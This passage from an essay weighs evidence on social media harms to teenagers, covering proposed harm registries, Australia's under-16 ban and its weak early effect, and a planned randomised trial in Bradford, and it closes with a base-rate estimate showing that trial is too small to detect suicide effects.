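Orben and Matias want the public to report harms to central registries, and governments to start testing precautions before anyone has proved they are needed. The less a company cooperates, the less evidence they would require before testing begins. A registry could give early warning of a new problem, but it would have the same weakness as BADD's list unless someone also worked out how many cases to expect by chance. Testing precautions early seems more promising, because a well-designed test may protect some people and show whether the danger is real.

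Australia has tried a precaution on a national scale, though without a comparison group. Since December 2025 it has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep out children under 16. Researchers followed 408 teenagers and found that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms three months later, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Some used fake accounts, and others used a friend's or relative's.

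Ferguson argues that the ban was unnecessary and did not work. It seems not to have worked so far, but that doesn't show it was unnecessary. If most children are still online, we can't tell from their mental health what would happen if they were offline.

We should learn more from a trial in the English city of Bradford. Bradford Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial* describes a plan to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 for six weeks from autumn 2026. An app will limit some of them to about an hour of social media a day and block it at night. According to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*, the researchers, led by Orben, will assign whole school year groups at random, so many friends will cut down together. Lightfoot and Lewer (2026), in *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions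 for under 16s*, expect results in spring or summer 2027.

Nobody ran a trial like this for comics or Dungeons and Dragons. The trial could show whether using less social media improves teenagers' sleep or reduces their anxiety over six weeks, but not what years of use do to them. It is also far too small to detect an effect on suicide. At a rate of 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year, researchers would expect about 0.05 deaths among 4,000 pupils in six weeks, whether or not they used the app.
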